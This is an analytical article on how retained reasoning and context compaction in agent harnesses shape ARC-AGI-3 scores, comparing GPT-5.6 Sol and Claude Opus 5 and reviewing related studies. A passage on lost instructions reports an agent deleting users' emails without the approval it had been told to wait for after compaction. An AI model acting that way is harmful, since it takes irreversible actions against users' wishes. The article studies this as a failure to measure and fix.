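The Qwen3 results suggest that unfamiliar conditions are not the whole explanation. The standard chat format for Qwen3 removes earlier reasoning, so these models are probably used to working without it. If they still score a few points higher with it, the earlier reasoning probably contains information they can use.

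### Remembering a thought or thinking again

A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can often make up for it by thinking again. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured how well this works on a small file-management task. The model had to move unlocked files into an archive without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background process switched a file between locked and unlocked. The model learned which file had changed but not its new state, so it had to work out the state from the history. All events and commands stayed visible in every condition.

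The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether it could see its earlier reasoning, then counted how often it tried to move or delete a locked file. Over eight turns, Qwen3-8B did so in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning and in 1.4–2.3% with it. Keeping the earlier reasoning changed the rate by only half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

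The benefit of keeping the reasoning became clear with sixteen turns, when the error rate was 4.6% if the model reasoned afresh each turn and 1.7% if it could also see its earlier reasoning. Keeping only the visible replies did not help; the error rate was 4.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 games can last hundreds of turns, and a player has to discover the rules as well as keep track of changes. Both should make earlier reasoning more valuable than it was in the file task. Rolling truncation adds to that value, because a model can't rebuild an idea from frames it no longer sees. But the two Qwen models were far smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effect may be a different size for Sol.

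### When does old reasoning get in the way?

An old conclusion may have been wrong from the start or become wrong when something changed. Mouseli and Moayedi tested the second case. They chose 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then added a later event that locked it. When the model answered without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its old notes available and in 10 without them.

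Fresh reasoning helped the model respond to the change, but it still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases where it could see its notes. These notes were part of its visible replies, which the Standard harness also keeps. A model can therefore still act on its own outdated conclusions when its private reasoning is discarded.

In other tests, models did better when they lost all their earlier reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested an AI agent on 80 tasks, split equally among coding, office work, security and the web. Without its reasoning history, the agent scored 71.8% instead of 62.7% and needed 63.6% less input. Some of this gain could be due to chance, because a different choice early in a task can change everything the agent does afterwards. Small changes to the history had large and irregular effects. Randomly deleting 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced the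 input by 60.5%, but deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%.

Keeping earlier reasoning may help less in conversation than in puzzles. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of dialogue: social role-play, emotional support, persuading someone to donate, and bargaining. Keeping the model's reasoning improved its average result in bargaining and lowered it in the other three. It also led the model to write less reasoning per decision in role-play and emotional support but more in persuasion and bargaining, so the reduction OpenAI saw with Sol does not occur in every task.

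Anthropic's documentation says that keeping thinking blocks has no negative effect on performance. The results for other companies' models make this doubtful as a general rule, though it may hold for Claude. OpenAI is more cautious, and recommends keeping reasoning from all turns when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay the same, and leaving it out when it is no longer relevant.

An ARC-AGI-3 game mostly meets OpenAI's condition for keeping reasoning between turns, because later levels build on the rules of earlier ones. The danger is that a model will keep believing a false theory after a lucky win, as Opus 4.7 did with its belief about clicks in ka59. With its full reasoning available, Opus 4.7 might have noticed its earlier doubts, or it might have found more arguments for the same mistake.

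In a game with hundreds of turns, a model that keeps all its reasoning runs out of space sooner than one that discards it, even if the reasoning is useful. OpenAI's harness had a limit of 175,000 tokens. If the model adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning to each full frame, the record reaches that limit after 19 turns, compared with about 42 for the frames alone.

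## What does compaction do that cutting off old messages does not?

Compaction condenses the record of play instead of deleting its oldest part, so information from any point in the game can survive. OpenAI found that with compaction instead of truncation, GPT-5.6 Sol better retained what it had learned in long games and scored higher with fewer output tokens. In research on other tasks, summaries beat truncation by a wide margin in one set of experiments and made almost no difference in another.

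### How OpenAI's compaction works

OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes an automatic version:

1. The developer sets a threshold in tokens. The guide's examples use 200,000.
2. The harness sends each new message as usual. When the record crosses the threshold, OpenAI's server starts a compaction pass, which condenses the record.
3. The server adds the result to its response as an encrypted "compaction item" and removes older material from the context.
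4. The model continues from the compaction item within the same response.
5. On the next turn, the harness sends only the new message and the ID of the previous response. A harness that stores the record itself has to send the compaction item back, but can delete everything before it.

The compacted item contains important facts and reasoning from the earlier conversation. With retained reasoning, the model's private thoughts are still in the record when the server condenses it. Developers can't read the item, and OpenAI doesn't intend people to interpret it.

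Developers can also choose when to run compaction. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, this version returns all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. That suits a chat in which the user writes little, but a game harness that sent every frame as a user message would save little space because all the grids would remain. OpenAI calls compaction a setting in its ARC-AGI-3 post, which suggests that it used the automatic version.

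Compaction was originally easier to inspect. Codex users once had to type a command, and the model then wrote a readable summary that became the start of the new context (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The encrypted item came later and, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. This could mean that it holds more than ordinary text, but OpenAI also calls it a summary in its current guide.

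Compaction was common well before the ARC-AGI-3 experiment. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced its first model trained to use compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven of them have a model condense the history once it reaches a threshold.

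### A rule from level 1 that matters on level 5

A harness can deal with a full context window in three main ways:

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation | The latest messages, word for word | Everything older | No extra step, but the record stays nearly full |
| The model's own notes | Whatever the model writes down and keeps copying | Anything it leaves out, often including its doubts | Some output tokens for each note |
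| Compaction | A condensed version of the whole record | Exact details, and sometimes important facts | An extra pass whenever the record fills up |

Suppose a model discovers on turn 12, in level 1, that a block pushed into a striped wall reappears on the opposite side of the screen. Striped walls don't appear again until level 5, which begins on turn 150.

With rolling truncation, if the record has room for 42 frames and the model's replies contain only its actions, all evidence of the rule is gone by about turn 54. On level 5, the model has to rediscover the rule by experimenting, and every experiment counts as an action. If it needs 30 actions instead of the human baseline of 20, its score for the level falls from 100% to 44%. Level 5 has a third of the weight in a five-level game, so the game score drops by 18.5 percentage points.

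To keep the rule in its own notes, the model writes it into its reply on turn 12 and has to copy it into newer replies at least three times before level 5. Each copy is only one sentence, but the model has to keep making them through three levels where the rule is useless.

With compaction and 5,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, the server first compacts the record after 19 turns. The rule the model discovered is still in the record then, so the model doesn't need to have written a note about it. Suppose each compaction shrinks the record to 15,000 tokens. By turn 150, the server has compacted it eight times. If the rule has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of lasting until level 5 is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The true figure could be higher, since a rule already in a short summary may be easier to keep.

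Compaction could also distort the rule. If the rule becomes "blocks pass through walls", the model may waste actions on ordinary walls and do worse than if it had forgotten the rule.

### Why a nearly full window is a problem

OpenAI objects to rolling truncation because it discards early observations, as in the example, and because it leaves the context window nearly full, which can slightly impair the model's performance.

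Other researchers have found larger effects. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though it still contained all the relevant information. Many agents therefore compact their history well before they run out of space.

In the example, the record grows from 15,000 to 175,000 tokens between compactions and averages about 95,000, or 54% of the limit. With truncation, it stays close to the limit once it has filled up. Compaction therefore also uses fewer input tokens per turn, about 105,000 compared with 175,000. That total includes about 10,000 tokens for reading the full record once for each compaction, averaged over the turns between compactions.

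Truncation also makes caching less effective because, as Bolin explains, the cache works only if the new prompt begins with the same text as the old one. Once the record is full, truncation changes its beginning on almost every turn, while compaction in the example changes it only about once every 18 turns.

### Do summaries beat truncation?

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family as Sol. Luna attempted 168 everyday tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with a context window small enough to fill up during the tasks.

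| What Luna could see | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 84.1% | 69.8% | 12.1 |
| Only the most recent messages | 53.2% | 18.5% | 30.0 |
| A summary and the latest exchange | 76.8% | 57.1% | 18.6 |

The summary recovered about three quarters of what truncation had lost. It also saved Luna many steps, which would directly improve a score on ARC-AGI-3. The advantage came from the medium and hard tasks, because Luna solved 95.9% of the easy ones with either method. The two methods ranked the same way with MiniMax-M3, a model from another company. The comparison may favour summaries somewhat, because Luna's longest inputs were about a third longer with them than with truncation.

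Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, found almost no benefit from compaction. Their agents tried to improve machine-learning programs, making 50 or 100 attempts at each task with 32,000 tokens of context. Across three OpenAI models and two benchmarks, a running summary improved results by an average of only 0.3% over truncation. Results improved by 8.6% when the agent instead kept a short digest of every attempt and could reopen the full version of any of them.

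The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. In AppWorld, truncation could remove facts that Luna needed later. The agents in the second study kept a separate library of lessons under every method, so they lost less when old attempts were removed. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to AppWorld in this respect, because a model in the Standard harness has no separate store for the rules it has learned. The success of the digests suggests that a single running summary is not the best design, so a harness for ARC-AGI-3 could keep one digest per level.

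### What gets lost in a summary?

Even a single compaction can make an agent fail a task it was on course to solve. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 web search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run of each task and had one of 12 models shorten the record to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the shortened record, with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point.

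On average, the agent now completed only 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries came fourth, at 59.5%. The strict limit on actions may explain some of the loss, since one extra step could turn a success into a failure. The result doesn't measure how well Sol works with OpenAI's own compaction, because Sol wrote ordinary text for other models to use, whereas in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment it continued from its own compacted record.

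The effect depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In coding tasks, much of it was in the edited files, and success rose from 64.0% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when it came three quarters of the way through. In web search, the agent's findings were mainly in the record, and success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% with the same delay. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the current frame shows where the objects are, but the rules the model has worked out exist only in its record.

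Missing information often made the agent repeat work it had already done. Some summaries also presented tentative ideas as settled, and this was more common in runs where the agent gave up or finished too early. This could be a serious problem in ARC-AGI-3, where models already tend to stick with false theories. A summary that keeps a theory but drops the doubts about it would make it harder to abandon.

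Summaries are especially likely to omit information that doesn't affect the next step. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for approval before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of those sessions, and in 28 of the 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In a larger set of tests, summaries and other forms of compression kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

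The striped-wall rule could disappear in the same way, since it's useless for three levels. To preserve instructions, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy them into a separate list, which the harness added to each summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived.

Most of these experiments used models that wrote summaries in response to a prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with compaction, so Sol may do better. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes how such training can work. The model writes a summary in the middle of a task and continues from it, so the training covers both the summary and the work that follows. But *RECAP* (2026) points out that the final result is a poor guide to the quality of any one summary, because many later actions also affect that result.

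### How errors persist

Each new summary draws on the previous one and whatever has happened since. If the previous summary left out a fact, the model can recover it only by discovering it again. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on the design of personal AI agents, describes such errors as silent, cumulative and impossible to undo once the original history is gone.

Some errors in summaries begin as guesses, because many compaction prompts ask for decisions and next steps that the model has to infer. Min and Chen examined 667 of Luna's summaries and found that 17.9% of the entries had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary. Among open to-do items, the share was 67.7%.

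Entries without a source were correct almost as often as the others (90.6% versus 92.2%), but the wrong ones could make a run fail. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary, and 25 of those entries either had no support in the apps' output or contradicted it. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave out meditation, and Luna deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

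Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but new ones replaced the rest, so each summary contained about four. Later summaries may contain more, because a guess copied from the previous summary counts as supported. When Min and Chen used a second model to remove unsupported entries, Luna's success rate rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, which suggests that these entries caused some of the failures.

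This kind of error can happen even more easily in ARC-AGI-3, because any goal in a summary starts as the model's guess. If the summary states a wrong guess as fact, the model may pursue that goal for the rest of the game.

### What can outside reviewers check?

Min and Chen could trace failures to individual entries because the summaries were readable. This isn't possible with OpenAI's encrypted items. ARC Prize can see the model's moves and visible replies, but not the reasoning that carries over between turns.

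ARC Prize based its earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on replays that showed the models' reasoning next to their actions. When the compaction item is encrypted, a reviewer who sees Sol ignore the striped-wall rule on level 5 can't tell from the replay whether compaction dropped the rule, distorted it, or kept it but Sol didn't use it.

*Compaction*, a guide to the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the software saves the full message history even when the model sees only a compacted version. Reviewers can check a readable summary against this history for omissions, but they can't do this with an encrypted item because they can read only the history. Encryption also makes it hard to follow the advice in *Agentic Context Management* (2026), which considers repeated compaction safe only if each pass includes a check for lost information.

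Reviewers can still test an encrypted item indirectly. Wang and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions after compaction to find out whether an instruction still affected their answers. A reviewer could similarly ask Sol what a striped wall does. This only checks information the reviewer thinks to ask about, so an invented rule could go unnoticed until the model acts on it.

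## How strong is the evidence for a threefold gain?

OpenAI's result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol plays ARC-AGI-3 much better when it can remember its earlier play. The factor of three is less certain. OpenAI ran the high-scoring test itself, published one combined figure for both settings, and did not report how many times it ran the games. Outside researchers later found large gains too, but of different sizes.

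### What OpenAI compared

Sol at max, its highest reasoning effort, scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in the Standard harness and 38.3% in the version that OpenAI rebuilt on its Responses API. It used about a sixth as many output tokens in the rebuilt version.

The lower figure comes from ARC Prize as well as OpenAI. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an MIT paper about a harness that shows the games to models as images, lists it among ARC Prize's published results, with a total of 10,619 actions. OpenAI therefore can't have exaggerated the gain by running the Standard harness badly.

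| Score | Games | Harness | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 55 semi-private | Standard | ARC Prize |
| 13.3% | 25 public | Standard | ARC Prize |
| 38.3% | 25 public | OpenAI's, with both settings | OpenAI |

Some reports compared the first and last rows, which come from different games. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a blog article, put the harness's value at "about five times the model's score", although it also mentions the 13.3%. The Decoder also compared 38.3% with 7.8%. This is an easy mistake because OpenAI's post opens with the 7.8%.

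ARC Prize still lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and lists no semi-private score for Sol with both settings on. Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private set if the settings multiplied its score by the same factor, or about 33% if they added the same number of points.

### All six levels of cd82

OpenAI's main example is cd82, the game with the container and the paint. Sol solved all six levels with both settings on, while no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level.

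The cd82 result explains little of the overall rise. Each game is worth 4% of the total score, so even a perfect score on cd82 would account for at most 4 points of the 25-point rise. The other 21 or more points came from games for which OpenAI gives no individual results.

Other AI systems had already finished cd82 with more elaborate harnesses. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that DreamTeam, a system in which several AI agents share a set of files, scored 79% and 90% on cd82 in two runs. A player who clears only five of the six levels can't score above 71%, so DreamTeam must have finished the game both times. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects results from outside developers, dates DreamTeam's entry to May 2026, two months before OpenAI's post.

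### How can a better score take less output?

A model that has to work out the rules and its plan again on every turn writes more and may also play worse. Suppose a game takes 100 actions. A model that starts over each turn and writes 6,000 tokens per action produces 600,000 tokens. A model that remembers might write 6,000 tokens for each of the first five actions, while it learns the rules, and 700 for each of the other 95. It would produce 96,500 tokens in total, about a sixth as many.

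The number of turns also matters. A model that plans well needs fewer actions, but it also plays more of the game if it clears more levels. OpenAI doesn't report how many actions its own run took, so its figures don't show how much of the saving came from shorter reasoning on each turn.

Developers pay for input as well as output, so a sixfold drop in output may cut the bill by less than a factor of six. If output made up 60% of the original bill and the cost of input stayed the same, the total would fall by half.

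Caching can also make it more expensive to drop old turns than to keep them. *When the harness decides success* tested this in an artificial memory test with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Dropping old turns used 10–16% fewer tokens than keeping the full history, but made the test 2.9 to 4.0 times as expensive. Cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, and the provider could reuse 94% of the input from its cache when the history stayed intact but only 48% when the harness kept cutting it.

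OpenAI did not publish the cost of either run. When ARC Prize later tested both features on GPT-6 Astra at max effort, the cost fell by about a third.

### How much did each setting contribute?

OpenAI presents the gain as an improvement from retained reasoning followed by another from compaction. It must therefore have looked at retained reasoning on its own, but it published no score for that setting alone. A full comparison would need scores for the harness with neither setting, with each setting alone, and with both. OpenAI gives only the scores with neither and with both.

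*When the harness decides success* tried to separate the effects in another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, using four public games. It also varied the sentence in the Standard harness's prompt that invites the model to take notes.

| What the harness does | Average score | Score on cd82 |
|---|---|---|
| Drops old turns, invites notes (Standard) | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1% | 41.1% |
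| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3% | 13.0% |
| Summarises old turns and keeps reasoning, no invitation | 71.8% | 73.0% |

When the model was not invited to take notes, summaries closed 43% of the gap between the first and last rows, and retained reasoning closed the other 57%. When it was invited to, summaries closed 86% of the gap without retained reasoning. Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve partly the same purpose, so how much either helps depends on whether the other is present. On cd82, summaries without notes hardly helped, and most of the gain came with retained reasoning.

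These shares could easily change because they rest on one counted run for each harness and game, and the researcher had to replace a failed run in one of the games. Counting the failed run instead would lower the share attributed to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. The researcher also chose games where ARC Prize had already published a large difference between the two harnesses. One setting could still have produced nearly all of Sol's gain.

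### What else changed with the harness?

OpenAI rebuilt the harness instead of switching on two options in the old one, so the two harnesses may differ in other ways. OpenAI discloses that its version limits the record to 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. It considers the two limits similar because most of the text consists of game grids, which use about one token per character.

That argument works well for the grids but not for the reasoning, which the new harness also has to fit within its limit. Ordinary English has roughly four characters per token. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per frame, the token limit leaves room for 19 turns, while the character limit would leave room for only seven. The larger token limit therefore lets Sol keep its exact reasoning for longer before compaction.

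Context size probably had a small effect on the score. When Han and colleagues cut the context in their own harness from 200,000 to 100,000 tokens, Sol's score fell by 0.4 points. But their harness stored every frame and the model's notes outside the context, so it depended less on the context than OpenAI's did.

The prompt could matter more. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the sentence inviting the model to take notes. Removing that sentence lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 27 points on average in the four-game experiment, at least when the harness did not keep its reasoning. If OpenAI removed it, the two settings also had to make up for that loss. Otherwise, Sol had both notes and retained reasoning.

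The stopping rules may also differ. According to Han and colleagues, the Standard harness limits the actions on each level and also ends a game after 12 hours. A model that thinks for a long time before each move can run out of time while it could still make progress. In one of the Gemini runs with the Standard harness, the median reply took 176 seconds, which leaves time for about 245 actions. The slowest run with retained reasoning had a median of 32 seconds, enough for 1,350 actions. Some of the benefit of retained reasoning could therefore come from faster replies.

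Two checks suggest that time limits explain only a small part of such gains. *When the harness decides success* rescored the Gemini runs using only the first 150 actions of each, and the gap between the two harnesses shrank from 63 to 54 points. Han and colleagues gave Sol 48 hours and up to 2,000 actions per game in a version of the Standard harness that used images, and Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. OpenAI does not report which limits it used.

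### Could the difference be luck?

ARC Prize's scores come from single runs, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its 38.3% does too.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measured run-to-run variation by testing one unchanged harness ten times on 20 of the public games. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so a typical run landed about 4 points from the average. If both of OpenAI's figures vary that much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The observed gain of 25 points is more than four times as large, so luck is very unlikely to explain all of it.

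The factor of three is less certain. The underlying gain would be about twofold if luck had lowered the first score by 4 points and raised the second by 4, and about 4.5-fold if luck had done the reverse. The true range may be narrower, since scores near zero have less room to vary.

Scores on single games can vary far more between runs than the average does. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the game ft09 twice in the same version of the Standard harness and scored 58% and 18%. That 40-point difference would change a 25-game average by only 1.6 points. *Workspace Optimization* found similarly stable scores for DreamTeam, 38.1% and 38.7% on the public set, although the researchers stopped the second run while 18 games were still in progress.

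Repeating the same 25 games cannot show how the settings would work on other games. Lehmann and Vahdati found that harness changes often help in some games and hurt in others. When they let models revise harnesses the models had written, the average score rose in 13 of 20 games and fell in seven. A different set of games could give a gain well above or below threefold.

The public games may also have been in Sol's training data, a possibility that Han and colleagues raise for their own results. This would not necessarily exaggerate the gain, because a model that had trained on a game could recognise it on every turn and would rely less on retaining its earlier reasoning.

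### Has anyone repeated the test?

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and designed the new harness after seeing the low score, so it could have tried several versions and published the best. This is less of a concern because both settings were already part of ChatGPT and Codex and contained no information about the games. But OpenAI's post includes no code, and it shows only a sped-up video of one game, cd82, instead of replays for all 25. ARC Prize publishes replays of its own runs, so outsiders can study those much more closely than OpenAI's higher-scoring runs.

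No outside group appears to have published an exact repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest test is by Han and colleagues, who added features to the Standard harness one at a time and ran Sol at max effort on the same 25 games. With images and longer limits, Sol scored 51.7%. When they replaced separate requests and truncation with one continuous conversation and OpenAI's compaction, it scored 65.8%. They used Codex, where OpenAI says reasoning stays available, so this step resembles OpenAI's two settings combined.

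The gain was 14 points, or a factor of 1.3. This is smaller than OpenAI's gain, but the settings can help less when frames are sent as images. An image of a frame takes about 308 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for a text grid, so the record can hold many more turns before the harness starts dropping them. Sol also started from a much higher score, so its score could not have tripled.

In the same experiment, replacing text with images raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 47.3%, a larger gain than OpenAI's two settings produced, even though the harness still sent the history afresh for each action. Han and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because they used Codex, while ARC Prize reached the model through the API. They suspect the images helped partly because they took up less of the context window, which left more room for reasoning.

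Han and colleagues list four systems from other developers that scored between 95% and 100% on the public games with Sol. All four had the model write programs to describe each game. Two of them, Retrodict and Tycho, appear on ARC Prize's community leaderboard with costs of $654 and $2,986. The developers report these scores themselves, and ARC Prize does not normally verify them. The scores make 38.3% plausible for Sol, but they don't show how much of it came from the two settings, because these systems gave the model far more help.

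Repeating the test exactly would not be difficult, because the games are public, both settings are available to any API customer, and ARC Prize's open-source test program records each run and produces an online scorecard. Running each of the four versions several times would show how much each setting contributes and how much scores vary by chance.

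## Did GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5?

No published test settles the question. When ARC Prize tested both models on the same games in its Standard harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. Sol scored 38.3% with both settings on, but that was on different games and in a different harness. Sol may have been better than Opus 5 with those settings, but nobody has published a score for Opus 5 with equivalent ones.

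### How Opus 5 took the lead

ARC Prize published the Opus 5 result on 24 July 2026, the same day as Anthropic's report on the model. Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times Sol's record from two weeks earlier and about 20 times the score of Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at High, the middle of its five levels of reasoning effort, because the testing window was short.

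Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, bringing the number solved to six out of 25. It played four of the five at or above human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which it said helped the model explore, plan and act on its own in unfamiliar games. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example from ar25, the game about reflections, in which Opus 5 cleared all eight levels in 294 actions and scored 100%. It had worked out an equation for the reflection by level 2 and extended the idea to two dimensions by level 8, where it sorted 60 targets into mirrored quadrants and calculated where every piece had to go before moving any.

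This account comes from a language model that reviewed the transcript of a single game for ARC Prize. According to its review, Opus 5 pursued elaborate, untested theories on one level before correcting itself, but failed experiments changed its understanding instead of trapping it in loops. Opus 4.8 had been much worse at learning from failed experiments. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of the game dc22 and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five contradictory theories.

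Training may also explain part of the improvement. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that it trained on the exact games.

Guanghan Ning tested this idea with Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a weak result on one game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score.

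### Who said that Sol was ahead?

OpenAI's post of 29 July does not mention Opus 5. OpenAI compares Sol only with itself, its predecessor GPT-5.5 and the average human tester. But it advises people who compare models to use tests with both settings on, which invites readers to compare the new score with other companies' scores.

The Decoder's headline attributes to OpenAI the claim that Sol beat Opus 5. The article describes Sol's 38.3% as "beating Opus 5's 30.2 percent" and cites OpenAI and X as its sources. According to secondhand accounts, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux made a similar claim in a post on X, calling Sol's result "state of the art". OpenAI's written report, however, does not claim a record.

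### The two results side by side

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, official test | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.16% | 7.78% | 38.3% |
| Games | 55 semi-private | 55 semi-private | 25 public |
| Harness | Standard | Standard | OpenAI's, with both settings |
| Reasoning effort | High | Max | Max |
| Tested by | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | OpenAI |
| Cost | $20,700 | $25,100 | Not published |

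The costs come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Alberto gives a lower figure for Sol, close to $20,000. By either figure, the two official runs cost roughly the same.

The first two columns differ in reasoning effort, and this probably worked against Opus 5. When ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels in the Standard harness, it scored 54.8% at high and 62.7% at max. Opus 5 gained less on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, scoring 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max. More effort does not always help, but it would have to lower Opus 5's score by 22 points to erase its lead.

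The first and third columns differ in almost every row, and two public games could account for the entire 8-point gap between them. Even if both models had played the same games, 8 points would not be a secure lead, because Lehmann and Vahdati's repeated runs suggest that the difference between two single runs typically varies by nearly 6 points by chance alone.

### What did Opus 5 score on the public games?

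A fair comparison with Sol's 38.3% requires Opus 5's total score on the 25 public games. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on those games and published replays, but its results summary doesn't include a total.

The published details give a rough minimum for Opus 5's score on the public games. It reached human level on four of them, which is worth about 16 points even if it scored nothing on the other 21. Sol scored 13.3% on the same set in the Standard harness, so Opus 5 was probably ahead on the public games too when neither model used provider settings.

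To reach 38.3% too, it needed to average about 27% on the other 21 games. That is possible without finishing any of them, since clearing the first four of six levels at human speed earns 48% of a game's score.

Individual games could favour either model. Sol completed cd82 with both settings on. Opus 5 presumably got no further than the first level of that game, since its results were already out when OpenAI described the game's leaderboard. Opus 5 got a perfect score on ar25, but OpenAI published no score for Sol on that game.

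### Are the public games easier?

Opus 5 has no score on the public games, and its 30.2% on the semi-private ones may not be a good substitute because the two sets may differ in difficulty. ARC Prize has described the public games both as easier and as harder. In June 2026, it cited their easier design to explain why Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them but only about 1.5% on the semi-private set.

The later testing policy, which calls the public games harder, also shows that scores on the two sets can differ widely. When ARC Prize checks an outside developer's system, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the two scores as "good agreement", compared with 3 points for ARC-AGI-2. Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% are 8.1 points apart, about half of what ARC Prize would accept between two scores of the same system.

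Several estimates of Opus 5's public score are possible, depending on how the two sets relate:

| Assumption | Estimated public score of Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Public games are harder, as the policy states | Below 30% |
| Opus 5 gains as many points as Opus 4.8 did | 34% |
| Opus 5 gains as many points as Sol did | 36% |
| Opus 5's score rises by the same factor as Sol's | 52% |

Opus 5 scores below Sol's 38.3% in the first three estimates and well above it in the last. Using the factor from Opus 4.8 would give 97%, which is impossible because at least 19 of the 25 games remained unsolved. Ratios between scores close to zero are poor predictors of a much stronger model's score.

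Converting Sol's score to a semi-private equivalent doesn't settle the question either. With both settings on, the estimate is about 22% or 33%, depending on the method, and Opus 5's 30.2% lies between the two.

ARC Prize does not explain why it changed its description. Which set is easier may depend on the model. If the public games had easier early levels but harder late ones, weak models, which rarely get past the early levels, would score higher on the public set, while strong models would score higher on the semi-private set. Opus 5 was stronger than any model ARC Prize had officially tested before it, so the results of Sol and Opus 4.8 may not show which set was easier for Opus 5.

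### Did Claude have the better API?

The official test's comparison would be unfair if the harness had kept Opus 5's reasoning but discarded Sol's. The Decoder reports a complaint of this kind, which says ARC Prize accessed Sol through an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features already available in Claude's API.

The APIs differ in this way, but a harness can leave out a model's earlier reasoning even when the API returns it. Whether the complaint is valid therefore depends on whether ARC Prize's harness sent Opus 5's earlier reasoning back to it.

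ARC Prize's general descriptions suggest it sent Opus 5 only visible text. Responding to OpenAI's result, it said official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings. In September, it described the Standard harness as a shared interface in which each model selects what to preserve in its visible notes. If the harness already worked that way in July, Opus 5 lost its private reasoning after every action, as Sol did.

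No published account of the Opus 5 run confirms this directly. ARC Prize's documentation describes separate harness configurations for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but does not specify whether the Anthropic configuration returned earlier reasoning. ARC Prize could settle this by publishing the requests it sent to Opus 5.

The same rules could still have hurt Sol more, because a model that habitually writes its thinking into its replies loses less when the harness discards its private reasoning. Until June 2026, the prompt only implied that a model's reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others it had tested, often replied with only an action, which left them no notes for later turns. It then rewrote the prompt to make the carry-over explicit. Both Sol and Opus 5 came after that change, but OpenAI still found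 only brief notes in Sol's attempts.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that ARC Prize had already talked at length with OpenAI about how to test its models, especially about compaction. He accepted general-purpose settings like OpenAI's as fair. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage. But Opus 5 could have been at a similar disadvantage, so the test did not necessarily favour it.

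### What could Opus 5 have gained from the same settings?

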